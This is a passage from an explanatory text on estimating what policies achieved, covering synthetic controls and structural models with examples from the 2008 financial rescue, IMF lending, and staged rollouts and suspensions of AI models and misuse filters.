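But perhaps no collapse was coming, and 10 banks in each group would have failed without the rescue. In that case, the rescue saved 5 banks in the first group and none in the second, and the estimate is again 5. The same four observed numbers fit both a rescue that prevented a catastrophe and one that gave a modest advantage to the banks that got the money. More data on the same two groups would make the estimate more precise, but we still couldn't tell which of the two happened.

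This limits what we can learn from the state comparison. A rate of 8.09 jobs per 1,000 people would be about 2.5 million jobs across about 310 million Americans. To get that total, we have to assume that TARP did nothing for Montana, which would be wrong if TARP kept the national banking system open. Berger and Roman acknowledge that their figures leave out any benefit from stabilising the whole system and so may be too low.

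Spillovers can also make an intervention look better than it was. Earlier work by the same economists found that rescued banks gained market share. If some of those gains came from unrescued banks that then cut their lending, the harm to those banks shows up in the comparison as a benefit of the rescue. The Mississippi comparison worked better partly because the St. Louis Fed left its banks without help and researchers could see what happened to them.

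An evaluator can sometimes measure a spillover if it is local. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied car theft after police began guarding certain institutions. Thefts on guarded blocks fell by about 75 per cent relative to other blocks, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) reanalyses their data using only blocks more than two blocks away as controls, and also tries forecasts as an alternative to a control group. Choosing distant controls would not have worked for American banks in October 2008, because none was far enough from the panic to serve as a clean control.

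### Introducing an AI safeguard in stages

Unlike the Treasury in 2008, an AI developer can decide in advance who gets a safeguard first. It could draw lots among countries or customer organisations, switch on a new filter for half of them in March and add the rest in May. Drawing lots removes selection bias, and the groups still waiting show what would have happened without the filter. Assigning whole organisations is more reliable than assigning single accounts, since a blocked user can easily open a second account.

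Choosing a comparison group is harder once several groups have the filter. Suppose the filter takes two months to reach full effect, cutting misuse from 40 requests per 10 million to 30 in the first month and 20 in the second. Region A gets it in March and region B in April. In April misuse falls by 10 in both regions, so comparing B with A suggests that the filter does nothing. A method by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna avoids this by comparing each group only with groups that have not yet received the filter, but no such group remains once the last region has it.

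Anthropic's Project Glasswing was another kind of staged introduction. In April 2026 the company announced that large technology firms had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so they could fix their own code before attackers had a comparable model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. Disclosures of flaws at the firms with access more than doubled, an increase of about 36 per firm per month.

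Anthropic chose the firms, so selection bias is a concern, although a placebo test that set the launch a year earlier found no effect. Outside researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' code also reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. This spillover probably helped firms without the model. To the extent that these researchers turned to Chinese products, the comparison also understates the model's effect on disclosures.

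Finding flaws is only a proxy for preventing attacks. Mosk reports that the share of the favoured firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4 per cent. If firms then disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6 per cent even though no attacks were prevented. The model may still have prevented attacks if their number would otherwise have risen, but the fall in the share is weak evidence of that, so an evaluator should look at the count first.

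Comparisons between companies can mislead when users blocked by one company switch to another. Suppose two companies each receive 100 successful harmful requests a day. One adds a filter that stops 60 of them, but users take 50 of those to the other company, where they succeed. The first company's count falls to 40 and the second's rises to 150. Difference-in-differences gives $-60 - 50 = -110$, or 110 fewer successful requests a day, but the total across both companies has fallen by only 10.

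Comparing countries with different laws can also understate a law's effect. If a developer improves its model to comply with the European Union's AI Act and sells the same version everywhere, Americans get the protection as well. Misuse may then fall equally in both places, and the comparison will show no effect even though the law worked. If the developer delays the European release instead, the difference in misuse will partly reflect the delay. Before comparing countries, the evaluator needs to find out which version each one received, and when.

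### Nineteen days without Anthropic's strongest models

Researchers can study a US government intervention from June 2026 that began and ended on known dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company three days later to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

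If an outcome shifts when a model disappears and shifts back when it returns, any rival explanation has to fit both changes, so a gradual trend is an unlikely cause. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used Fable 5's suspension to study productivity, measured as the share of proposed code changes that developers added to their projects within a week. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 people who used Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and never Fable 5.

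With Fable 5 available, the share of changes accepted was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This suggests that losing the model under the government's order did little to stop developers finishing their work. However, the share could not have risen much, because more than nine in ten changes were accepted anyway. In a sample that Hua examined, authors approved 95 per cent of the accepted changes themselves.

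The suspension is harder to use for measuring effects on safety. The order removed only Anthropic's two newest models, and most of the Fable 5 users' work moved to Opus 4.8, so the comparison is between Fable 5 and the next best tool, not between Fable 5 and no AI. Anthropic, which opposed the order, reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. If so, the suspension would have done little to reduce that danger.

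Lifting the curbs also did not restore the earlier conditions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Reuters reports that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Express Tribune, 2026). In the same period, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Any of these changes could explain a fall in misuse after 1 July, and the "before" period lasted only three days.

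We could still learn from frequent events, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could check whether these requests to Opus 4.8 rose on 13 June and fell again in July. That rise and fall would show how much misuse had moved to Opus 4.8 instead of stopping. Anthropic would have to run the same filter over both models' logs, because Fable 5's own filter blocked more borderline requests.

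Nineteen days is far too short to judge rare harm. Suppose Fable 5 would have enabled two serious cyberattacks a year. That averages 0.1 attacks over 19 days, so there was a 90 per cent chance that none would have happened even with the model switched on. By the rule of three, 19 days without an attack rule out only rates above about 58 a year. At two attacks a year, a period without an attack would become surprising only after about 18 months. Harm can also be delayed. Someone who got help from Fable 5 on 11 June might not have attacked anyone until the autumn, and comparing by date would then wrongly attribute the attack to the restored model.

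## Synthetic controls: building a comparison from several untreated cases

Richardson and Troost could compare the two halves of Mississippi because the halves were so alike. Most interventions affect a single country, state or company, and often no other case is similar enough to serve as a comparison. In 2003 the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal faced this problem when they estimated the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They compared the region with a weighted mix of other Spanish regions, a method now known as synthetic control.

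### Choosing the mix

Suppose a country's output index stands at 10 and then 12 in the two years before an intervention. Donor A, a country without the intervention, is at 8 and then 10, and donor B is at 14 and then 16. Neither is a good match, but a mix of two-thirds A and one-third B fits both years exactly:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 14 = 10, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 16 = 12$$

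After the intervention, A reaches 20 and B reaches 26, so the same mix is now at 22. If the treated country is at 15, the estimated effect is $15 - 22 = -7$.

Difference-in-differences would also give −7 here, because both donors grew by 10. The two methods give different results when the donors grow by different amounts. If B had reached 32, the synthetic value would be 24 and the effect −9. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of the donors would give −10, because it gives B a weight of one half instead of one third.

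With more donors and more characteristics to match, a computer has to search for the weights. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out the calculation. Let case 1 be the treated one and cases 2 to $J+1$ the donors, and let $X_{hj}$ be the value of characteristic $h$ for case $j$ before the intervention. The weights $w_j$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{k} v_h \left( X_{h1} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j X_{hj} \right)^2} \qquad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j = 1$$

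Here $v_h$ is the importance of matching characteristic $h$. The effect at a later time $t$ is the gap between the treated case and the mix:

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}$$

Abadie's running example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West Germany's GDP per head. The best mix of the 16 donor countries is 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. In the 1980s the mix's GDP per head averaged $15,802, against $15,809 in West Germany and $13,669 for a plain average of all 16 countries. After 1990 West Germany fell behind the mix.

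Because the list of countries and weights is so short, readers can dispute it. Someone who thinks reunification drew investment away from Austria can see that Austria has the largest weight and conclude that the estimate understates the harm. An ordinary regression also gives each donor an implicit weight, but researchers rarely calculate it. For West Germany, four of those weights are negative, including −9 per cent for Greece, and a negative weight is hard to interpret as part of a comparison.

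A close match is persuasive only if it lasts, because with two years of data and many donors, some mix will fit by accident. The West German mix tracks the real country for three decades before reunification. It also passes backdating, a false-date test like Berger and Roman's. When the test sets reunification in 1980, the mix still follows West Germany through the 1980s, and the gap still opens around 1990. Leaving out any one of the five countries in the mix doesn't change the direction of the result either.

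### Placebo tests

A gap after the intervention may still be due to chance. To judge this, researchers pretend that each donor in turn received the intervention, build a synthetic control for it from the other cases, and measure the gap that follows. Since the donors did not actually receive the intervention, their gaps show how large the method's errors tend to be.

Some donors are hard to match even beforehand, so Abadie divides the typical gap after the intervention by the typical gap before it. If $r_j$ is this ratio for case $j$, the p-value is the share of all cases whose ratio is at least as large as the treated one's:

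$$p = \frac{\text{number of cases with } r_j \ge r_1}{J+1}$$

The count always includes the treated case, so $p$ can't be lower than 1 divided by the total number of cases. When California began a large anti-smoking programme in 1988, 38 other states could serve as donors. California's ratio was the largest of the 39, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. With four donors, the lowest possible value is 0.2, however large the effect. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 donors.

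Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, leave out two cases at a time, which yields many more comparisons from a small sample. Their p-value for California is 0.024, almost the same as the ordinary test's, but their test can also detect large effects in samples too small for the ordinary test to detect any. However, for five cases and a 5 per cent threshold, their theory guarantees only that false alarms occur at most one time in five, although the rate in their simulations was usually far lower.

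Both tests assume that every case was equally likely to receive the intervention. Lei and Sudijono calculate that the California result could lose significance if some states' chances differed from an equal share by a factor of about 1.4. They call that robust to moderate bias, but the margin seems small for a state that chose its own tobacco policy. The assumption barely makes sense for some events, such as German reunification, where Abadie points out that France had no country to reunify with.

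### Rescues by the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has lent to governments in financial trouble often enough to provide many cases to study. Growth usually falls until about the time of the loan and then recovers. But it does much the same in crises where the IMF doesn't lend, so a before-and-after comparison makes the loans look more effective than they are.

Kuruc (2021), in *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?*, therefore compared 149 crises that led to an IMF rescue with 120 that didn't. All were banking, currency or debt crises between 1970 and 2013. He matched each rescued country with its own mix of unrescued ones. Each country in the mix had to have the same type of crisis and a growth rate within 9 percentage points of the rescued country's in every year used for matching. He chose these rules partly by running placebo tests on the unrescued crises,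 where the true effect of a rescue has to be zero. Without tight limits on growth, the method could match a mild crisis by averaging a boom with a collapse, and it then predicted the recovery badly.

In the first five years, output in the rescued countries was higher by an average of nearly 2 per cent of GDP a year. The gap peaked at 2.8 per cent in the third year and had almost disappeared by the sixth, because the unrescued countries caught up. So the rescues seem to have brought recovery forward without making countries permanently richer. The loans averaged 3.3 per cent of a year's GDP, and the total gain over the whole period was about 8.7 per cent.

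One objection is that the IMF wants its money back, so it may lend to countries that are about to recover anyway. Kuruc tested this with the IMF's published forecasts for 156 crises since 1990. If the IMF could identify strong recoveries in advance, its forecasts should predict them even after controlling for the type of crisis and growth in the crisis year. With those controls, the forecasts had little predictive power, and it was not statistically significant.

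This check makes deliberate selection by the IMF much less likely, but it can't rule out a cause of recovery that the IMF doesn't recognise and that still accompanies its loans. For example, governments that are willing to negotiate with the IMF may also be quicker to fix their own problems. The average also leaves out 31 of the 149 rescues because no unrescued crisis was similar enough to them. Most of these were debt crises or several crises at once, so the results are least informative about some of the most complicated emergencies.

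### Four states where the banks did stop paying

Researchers studying the 2008 rescue observe an economy whose banks stayed open and have to infer what a shutdown would have done. Shutdowns did happen in four American states between 1983 and 1991. In each state, mismanagement or fraud at one institution threatened a state-run deposit insurance fund, depositors elsewhere panicked, and the governor suspended payments at the institutions the fund insured. *Payments Crises and Consequences* (Koch, Chen and colleagues, 2020) built a synthetic control for each state from the rest of the country.

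| State | What happened to deposits | Economy at the time | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, 1983 | Three insolvent institutions shut; elsewhere, only savings deposits became hard to withdraw | Growing | None found |
| Ohio, 1985 | Most closed for two weeks, then allowed $750 a month per account | Growing | None found |
| Maryland, 1985 | Withdrawals limited to $1,000 a month per account | Growing | None found |
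| Rhode Island, 1991 | Accounts frozen; about half the money still locked up in spring 1992 | In recession | Severe |

On 1 January 1991, Rhode Island's governor closed 45 financial institutions that held over 18 per cent of the state's deposits. For unemployment, the synthetic Rhode Island is a weighted average of Massachusetts (64 per cent), Delaware (20 per cent), Michigan (14 per cent) and New Hampshire (2 per cent). Over the next six years, the unemployment rate averaged 0.86 percentage points higher in the real state than in the synthetic one, which adds up to about 246,000 extra months of unemployment across the state's workers.

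Koch and colleagues checked for other explanations. To test whether Rhode Island recovered slowly from every recession, they reran the analysis from four dates in the early 1980s, and each time the state recovered faster than its synthetic control. The state raised its minimum wage that April, but by less than most other states did. Lenders in general didn't pull out either, since total lending in Rhode Island rose in 1991 while it fell in neighbouring states.

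The effect on the state's total output is much less certain. Only some of the donors shared in the technology and finance booms of the 1990s, so a small change in the weights changes the estimate a lot. Koch and colleagues put the probability that the shutdown had reduced output after five years at about 80 per cent.

We also can't tell from four cases why Rhode Island suffered and the others didn't. Its shutdown was the longest and the only one during a recession, and either could explain the difference. The 0.86-point estimate compares Rhode Island with states that had no banking scandal. A governor who had rescued depositors on the first day would still have faced the losses that caused the panic, so the estimate somewhat overstates the benefit of an immediate rescue.

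Even so, disasters that did occur are the best guide to those that didn't, because they reveal an outcome that a successful rescue hides. The expected benefit of a rescue is the fall in the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage a disaster would do:

$$\text{expected harm averted} = (p_0 - p_1) \times \text{damage}$$

Rhode Island provides evidence about the damage, but not about $p_0$, the chance in October 2008 that American banks would have stopped paying without help.

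Koch and colleagues used Rhode Island to estimate how a comparable national shutdown would have affected unemployment. The actual rate in December 2010 was 9.3 per cent, and they put a 75 per cent probability on a rate of at least 10.2 per cent had there been a shutdown. Their estimate may well be too low. In 1991 the Federal Reserve rushed cash to Rhode Island, healthy federally insured banks stayed open, and people who lost their jobs could move to another state. Far less outside help would have been available in a national shutdown. But Rhode Island's politicians delayed repayment while they argued about who should bear the cost, and the federal government might have moved faster.

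### Firms connected to Timothy Geithner

Synthetic controls can also improve an event study. About an hour before the stock market closed on Friday 21 November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, would be the next Treasury Secretary. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examines whether investors expected this to help financial firms whose executives knew him. It identifies these firms mainly from meetings in his official diary.

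They began with abnormal returns and a regression that allowed for size, profitability and debt. But shares in banks that dealt with the New York Fed may have moved together for reasons those figures don't capture. So for each connected firm, they also built a mix of unconnected firms whose shares had moved like its own each day over 250 earlier trading days. They averaged the gaps between the connected firms and their mixes, giving more weight to the closest matches, and compared the result with those for 5,000 randomly drawn groups of unconnected firms.

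The estimated gain for connected firms under this method was 6.0 per cent by the end of the first full trading day and 12.4 per cent after ten days. The effect in the final hour of that Friday was not significant, although it had been in the ordinary regressions.

The advantage of synthetic controls is clearest in a test where Acemoglu and colleagues repeated both analyses on 100 trading days without major news about Geithner. A sound test at the 5 per cent level should give about five false alarms. The regression gave too many, while the synthetic controls for one-day returns gave four. Over ten-day windows the synthetic controls also gave too many, so the 6.0 per cent estimate is better supported than the 12.4 per cent estimate.

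Even a better comparison, however, can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. The government rescued Citigroup that same weekend, and Citigroup had more meetings with Geithner than any other firm. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore dropped the tenth of firms whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's, which left only 12 firms with meetings in Geithner's diary. Connected firms also lost value in January 2009, when unpaid taxes put Geithner's confirmation in doubt. This supports their case, though the effect was smaller and less certain. They consider corruption implausible and suggest that investors expected a Treasury Secretary in a crisis to rely on people he already knew. The changes in share prices don't show whether the firms received any favours.

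### When the method fails

A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. In the example with donors at 20 and 26, no choice of weights could have produced a synthetic value of 5. If we again score a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0, and none of the donors had a catastrophe, the synthetic value is 0 whatever the weights are. The estimated number of catastrophes averted is then also 0, even if the safeguard did prevent one. The method can therefore estimate the effect on a catastrophe only if at least one comparable case had one.

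The same arithmetic is a problem when the treated case is extreme. If a country stands at 20 before the intervention and its donors at 8 and 14, no mix of them will match it. Abadie advises against using the method when the fit is poor. Researchers sometimes match growth rates instead of levels, as Kuruc did, but that assumes a country at 20 would grow like countries at 8 and 14. In the simulations in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026), different programs for the same method gave substantially different results, especially when the treated case and the donors overlapped poorly.

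Shocks that hit every donor can also bias the estimate. A recession that affects the treated case and the donors equally cancels out. But if the donors all suffer something that the treated case would have escaped anyway, the estimate wrongly attributes the difference to the intervention. And if the rescue also protects the donors, as it may have protected GE Capital, the estimate leaves out that benefit. In October 2008 the panic was worldwide, so there was no unaffected group of rich countries from which to build a comparison.

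Researchers can avoid spillovers by taking donors from other decades. Terzi (2019), in *The Euro Crisis and Economic Growth*, compared Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus after 2010 with over 200 earlier episodes from around the world, mainly by matching on propensity scores. At the worst point, the five countries' GDP per head had fallen 11 percentage points further than in the comparison episodes, and a synthetic control led to similar conclusions. This approach requires assuming that a crisis in the 1980s would unfold in much the same way today, and for AI there are no earlier decades to take donors from.

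### Prospects for AI

The method looks weak for comparing leading AI companies. If one of five companies adopts a safeguard, the ordinary placebo test can't give a p-value below 0.2. The other four probably already have similar safeguards or will add them within months, which removes them from the donor pool. The company with the most capable model may have no match among the rest, and new models arrive so often that there is little time to establish a good fit.

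Studies that compare countries can also have few untreated cases. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines what happened when a petition site gave users in some countries an AI writing tool. Its synthetic control was built from three countries, Australia, India and New Zealand. Petitions written with access to the tool were longer and more complex than the synthetic control predicted, and did worse on the measures of success. But with only three comparison countries, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25, so this part of the analysis can only support other evidence.

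The method works better with smaller units. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) applies it to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent, and to the closure soon afterwards of MrDeepfakes, a large site for faked pornography. The treated case is the section for AI fakes on another website, and the donors are that site's 32 other sections. With 32 donors, the p-value can be as low as 0.03. The paper finds that neither event did much to stop the activity.

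The law may still have deterred some people. Former MrDeepfakes users may have moved to the website in the study, and their posts could have hidden a drop in posting by its existing users. If some of the donor sections also carried material the law covers, the law would have affected them too.

An AI developer could apply this design to its own logs. Suppose it plans a new filter for requests about biological weapons and already counts 39 other kinds of harmful request each week. It could build a mix of those 39 that tracks the bioweapons requests over the previous year, then see whether the two diverge once the filter is on. It would have to drop any category that users might switch to when blocked, such as chemical weapons. As in an event study, it would also need a count of misuse that doesn't depend on the filter.

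The result would be an estimate of how much the filter reduced misuse of the model, not of how many pandemics it prevented. But the estimate would be hard to manipulate, because the weights depend only on data from before the intervention and the developer can publish them before switching the filter on.

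## Structural models: simulating the world without the intervention

When there are no unaffected cases to build a synthetic control from, as in October 2008, economists can simulate one with equations. They write equations for how they think the system works, fit them to data and check that the equations reproduce what happened. Then they remove the policy from the equations, run them again and compare the two runs.

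A toy version needs only two equations. Suppose the credit spread $s$ rises with the level of panic $p$ and falls by $c$ points for every 100 billion dollars of capital that the government puts into banks. GDP then drops by $k$ per cent for each point of spread:

$$s = p - cK, \qquad \text{fall in GDP} = k \times s$$

Take $p = 5$, $K = 2$, $c = 1$ and $k = 1.5$. The spread is 3 points and GDP falls by 4.5 per cent, which we suppose is what happened. With $K = 0$, the spread is 5 points and GDP falls by 7.5 per cent, so the capital averted a loss of 3 per cent of GDP. Real models have far more equations, but a policy often enters through only a few, which are the ones to check.

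### Four simulations of the same recession

In *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End*, Blinder and Zandi (2010) used Moody's Analytics' regular forecasting model to simulate the American economy from 2008 to 2012. (Zandi is the firm's chief economist.) They ran the simulation four times: with everything the government did, without the financial measures, without the fiscal stimulus, and without either. The financial measures included TARP, the Fed's asset purchases and the 2009 stress tests, which checked whether large banks could survive a deeper recession. The stimulus was about $1 trillion of tax cuts and extra spending. The table gives GDP in billions of dollars at 2005 prices.

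| Simulation | Fall in GDP, peak to trough | Peak unemployment | GDP in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the government did | about 4% | 10% | 13,366 |
| No financial measures | about 6% | 13% | 12,665 |
| No fiscal stimulus | about 5% | nearly 12% | 12,908 |
| Neither | close to 12% | 16.5% | 11,816 |

In Blinder and Zandi's simulation with no policy response, the economy has about 8.5 million fewer jobs in 2010 and keeps shrinking into 2011. They call this a 1930s-like depression, though the real one was deeper, with American output falling by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Removing only the financial measures produces a recession much worse than the actual one, but nothing close to the 1930s.

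They also notice that the joint effect of the two policies is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and explain that the policies reinforced each other. But their figures imply that the policies partly overlapped, like the capital and the guarantee in the earlier example. Removing the financial measures alone lowers GDP in 2010 by $701 billion, and removing the stimulus alone lowers it by $458 billion, which adds up to $1,159 billion. Removing both lowers it by $1,550 billion. The financial measures therefore added $701 billion with the stimulus in place and $1,092 billion without it, and the stimulus likewise did more without the financial measures.

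The first row of the table is partly a forecast too, because Blinder and Zandi were writing in July 2010. They expected GDP to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2011 and 5.1 per cent in 2012. Growth was much slower, averaging 2.1 per cent a year from mid-2009 to mid-2015. They later partly blamed cuts in government spending and higher taxes from 2011 on, which is reasonable, since a model can't predict what Congress will do. Still, the model had trouble predicting the world we can observe, where we can check its errors.

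### How the policy enters the equations

The stimulus was easy to add to the model because economists have often simulated tax cuts and public spending. There was no ready-made equation for a government buying shares in nine banks over a weekend, so Blinder and Zandi treated the financial measures as ways of lowering credit spreads. The most important of these was the TED spread, the gap between the interest rates on three-month loans between banks and on three-month Treasury bills. It reached 4.5 percentage points at the height of the panic and was back to about a quarter of a point by mid-2010.

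They name the variables in their equation for this spread but do not publish its coefficients. In a simple linear form, it would be:

$$\text{spread} = a + b_1 D + b_2 E - b_3 K$$

$D$ is the share of bank loans on which borrowers had fallen behind, and $E$ is the stock market value lost in failing financial firms, which stands in for panic. $K$ is the capital that banks raised through TARP and after the stress tests. Blinder and Zandi added $K$ to the ordinary version of the model for this exercise, and they also added the Fed's assets to the equations for mortgage rates and long-term government bond yields.

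The rest of the model then works as usual. A smaller spread lowers the interest rates on credit cards and many mortgages, and makes banks more willing to lend to builders and other firms. People and companies spend more, and employers hire more workers. Setting $K$ to zero reverses these effects.

The estimated benefit of the capital therefore depends on $b_3$, and the data provide little information about it. Capital began to reach the banks in October 2008, close to the spread's peak. The FDIC's guarantee, new Fed loans and several foreign rescues arrived in the same month. Any series that starts at zero in October 2008 and rises for a year will look as if it lowered the spread, even if the panic was fading by itself. The easing of the panic probably also caused some of the rise in $K$, because $K$ includes money that banks raised from private investors, who are more willing to buy bank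 shares once a panic has eased.

Blinder and Zandi knew that this was the weak point. They say "the key question" is how much of the fall in spreads to credit to the policies, and that they tried several assumptions about it. But the appendix they cite describes only one set of equations and gives no results for any other, so it leaves out the most important test, which is how much the results change under different assumptions.

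John Taylor, who also doubted the Fed's loan auctions, objected at the time that simulating a model with and without a policy only shows what the model's builders put into it. That is a little too harsh, because the data could have given a $b_3$ close to zero. But the data covered only one crisis, so they could not have ruled out a much smaller value than the one Blinder and Zandi used.

### The 2015 update and Dean Baker's objection

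Five years later Blinder and Zandi repeated the exercise for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington think tank, using a revised model and more data. CBPP's *The Financial Crisis* estimates that without any response, GDP would have fallen by close to 14 per cent, unemployment would have peaked at just under 16 per cent, and more than 17 million jobs would have been lost. It also estimates that the whole response added 8.5 million jobs in 2010, the same figure as in the earlier study.

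Blinder and Zandi's original estimates held up well, as they say, but both studies come from the same two economists and successive versions of the same model. If the first study overstated how much capital reduced spreads, the second could easily contain the same error. Agreement between the studies shows that the answer is stable when the data are updated, but showing whether it is right would require a different model or evidence from outside any model.

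Dean Baker, whose alternative to TARP was a much larger stimulus, objects to the no-response scenario, in which the government does nothing while unemployment climbs for about three years. Blinder and Zandi's table gives his objection some support. Without the financial measures, the actual stimulus raises 2010 GDP by $849 billion, nearly twice its effect when the banks had already been rescued. A larger stimulus would presumably have done more, although the model cannot show whether Congress would have agreed to one.

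The best defence is that Blinder and Zandi were estimating the combined effect of all the government's measures, so the right comparison is a world without any of them. They don't claim to know what TARP did by itself, and they state in an endnote that they didn't try to separate its effect from that of the Fed's purchases. Anyone who cites their figure of 8.5 million jobs as the effect of the bank rescue is misusing the study.

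The no-response simulation also includes some policy responses. Unemployment benefits still rise as people lose their jobs, and the Fed still cuts interest rates to zero. According to another endnote, the Fed also eases credit in all four simulations, by an amount that depends on how far below zero the model would set interest rates if it could. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which includes the Fed's asset purchases among the policies being tested.

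Some simplifications make the no-response world too mild. Blinder and Zandi hold growth in the rest of the world fixed, so foreign demand for American exports holds up even as the US economy collapses. They admit that this overstates how much a cheaper dollar would have helped. Their spread equation also can't represent bank closures like those in Rhode Island in 1991. They write that a collapse of the whole financial system, which many people credit the rescue with preventing, is difficult to trace out.

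### A model built around frozen markets

In *The Great Escape?* (2017), Marco Del Negro, Gauti Eggertsson, Andrea Ferrero and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki started from the freeze in financial markets and asked a narrower question about what the Fed achieved by lending and swapping assets that people could easily sell for assets they couldn't.

In their model, some people in each quarter find a good investment and need money for it. They can sell all of their government bonds, $B$, at once. They can sell only a fraction $\phi$ of their private assets, $N$, such as claims on companies. Leaving aside new borrowing, they can raise:

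$$\text{funds} = B + \phi N$$

Suppose an investor holds 20 of government bonds and 100 of private assets, and can normally sell 30 per cent of the private assets in a quarter, so can raise 50. If the market freezes and that share, $\phi$, drops to 15 per cent, the investor can raise only 35, and investment falls. The Fed then swaps 10 of government bonds for 10 of the private assets. The investor now holds 30 of bonds and 90 of private assets, and can raise 43.5. The swap restores more than half of the lost funding without making anyone richer.

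Normally a central bank could offset the freeze by cutting interest rates, but in the model, as in late 2008, rates soon reach zero and cannot go lower. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so weak spending turns into lost output. The zero limit therefore makes the asset swaps far more valuable than in an ordinary recession.

In the baseline simulation, the fall in output would have been 30 per cent larger without the Fed's swaps. For example, a 5 per cent fall with the swaps would have been a 6.5 per cent fall without them. The model produces a repeat of the Great Depression only if people expect the freeze to last longer than they do in the baseline. Expecting a longer freeze does more damage because people who foresee years of weak income and falling prices cut their spending straight away.

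The four economists calibrated the model, meaning they chose many of its numbers to match known facts instead of estimating everything together. Some, such as how often firms change their prices, are standard values in such research. They chose the size of the freeze to match the extra price that investors paid for safe, easily sold government bonds after Lehman failed, and scaled the swaps to the Fed's actual programmes. The expected length of the freeze is much harder to determine because it depends on what people believed in the autumn of 2008. Depending on the length chosen, the model implies that the Fed prevented either a somewhat deeper recession or a depression.

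The model has no banks, so it has no bank runs. The freeze comes from outside the model and ends by itself, so the Fed can soften its effects but can't shorten it. If the Fed's facilities helped mainly by calming people and getting markets moving again, the 30 per cent leaves out most of their benefit. The model also omits possible harms, such as the risks investors might take once they expect the Fed to swap their unsaleable assets next time.

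Blinder and Zandi's model and the one used by Del Negro and his colleagues have almost nothing in common in their design, so their rough agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the 2010 and 2015 studies. Neither model produces a depression in its main results when only the financial measures are missing. To get one, Blinder and Zandi have to remove the stimulus as well, and Del Negro and his colleagues have to lengthen the freeze. The evidence therefore better supports the view that the financial measures averted a considerably worse recession, rather than a depression, though neither model can simulate a banking system that stops working.

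### Testing how much the answer depends on an assumption

To build a structural model, researchers must write down their assumptions, which anyone can then criticize. An economist who adds $K$ to an equation makes a more specific claim than one who says "the banks would have collapsed", which could mean many things. But a written assumption can still be false, and the usual check, whether the model reproduces history, is weaker than it sounds.

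The toy model from the start of this section shows why. The real spread was 3 points with 200 billion dollars of capital in the banks. We assumed that each 100 billion lowered the spread by 1 point. If the effect was only half a point, panic must have been 4 instead of 5 to produce the same spread of 3. Sensitivity analysis means rerunning the model with different values to see how much the answer changes. The last two columns of the table show the GDP loss that the capital averted.

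| Effect of capital, $c$ | Panic needed to fit history, $p$ | Averted if $k = 1$ | Averted if $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 7 | 4% | 6% |

(If $k$ is 1, something other than the spread must have caused a third of the 4.5 per cent fall in GDP.)

Every cell fits the history perfectly, but the largest estimate is six times the smallest. More data on GDP or the spread during the rescue would not narrow the range, because all six versions produce the same figures for the world with the rescue and different figures only for the world without it. In a real model, separate measures of panic, such as loan delinquencies, narrow the choice between versions somewhat, but much less when the study covers only one crisis.

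Over the ranges in the table, changing $c$ multiplies the answer by four, while changing $k$ multiplies it by one and a half. An evaluator with an extra month should therefore spend it looking for better evidence about $c$, which event studies can help provide.

Asking which value would change the verdict is often more useful. Suppose the rescue cost 2 per cent of GDP. If $k$ is 1.5, it was worth the money as long as $c$ is above about 0.67. If $k$ is 1, $c$ has to be above 1. People who can't agree on the value of $c$ may still agree on whether it is above 0.67. The range of values tested also needs a justification, because testing only values between 0.9 and 1.1 will make the answer look steady.

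### Anthropic's six-week delay

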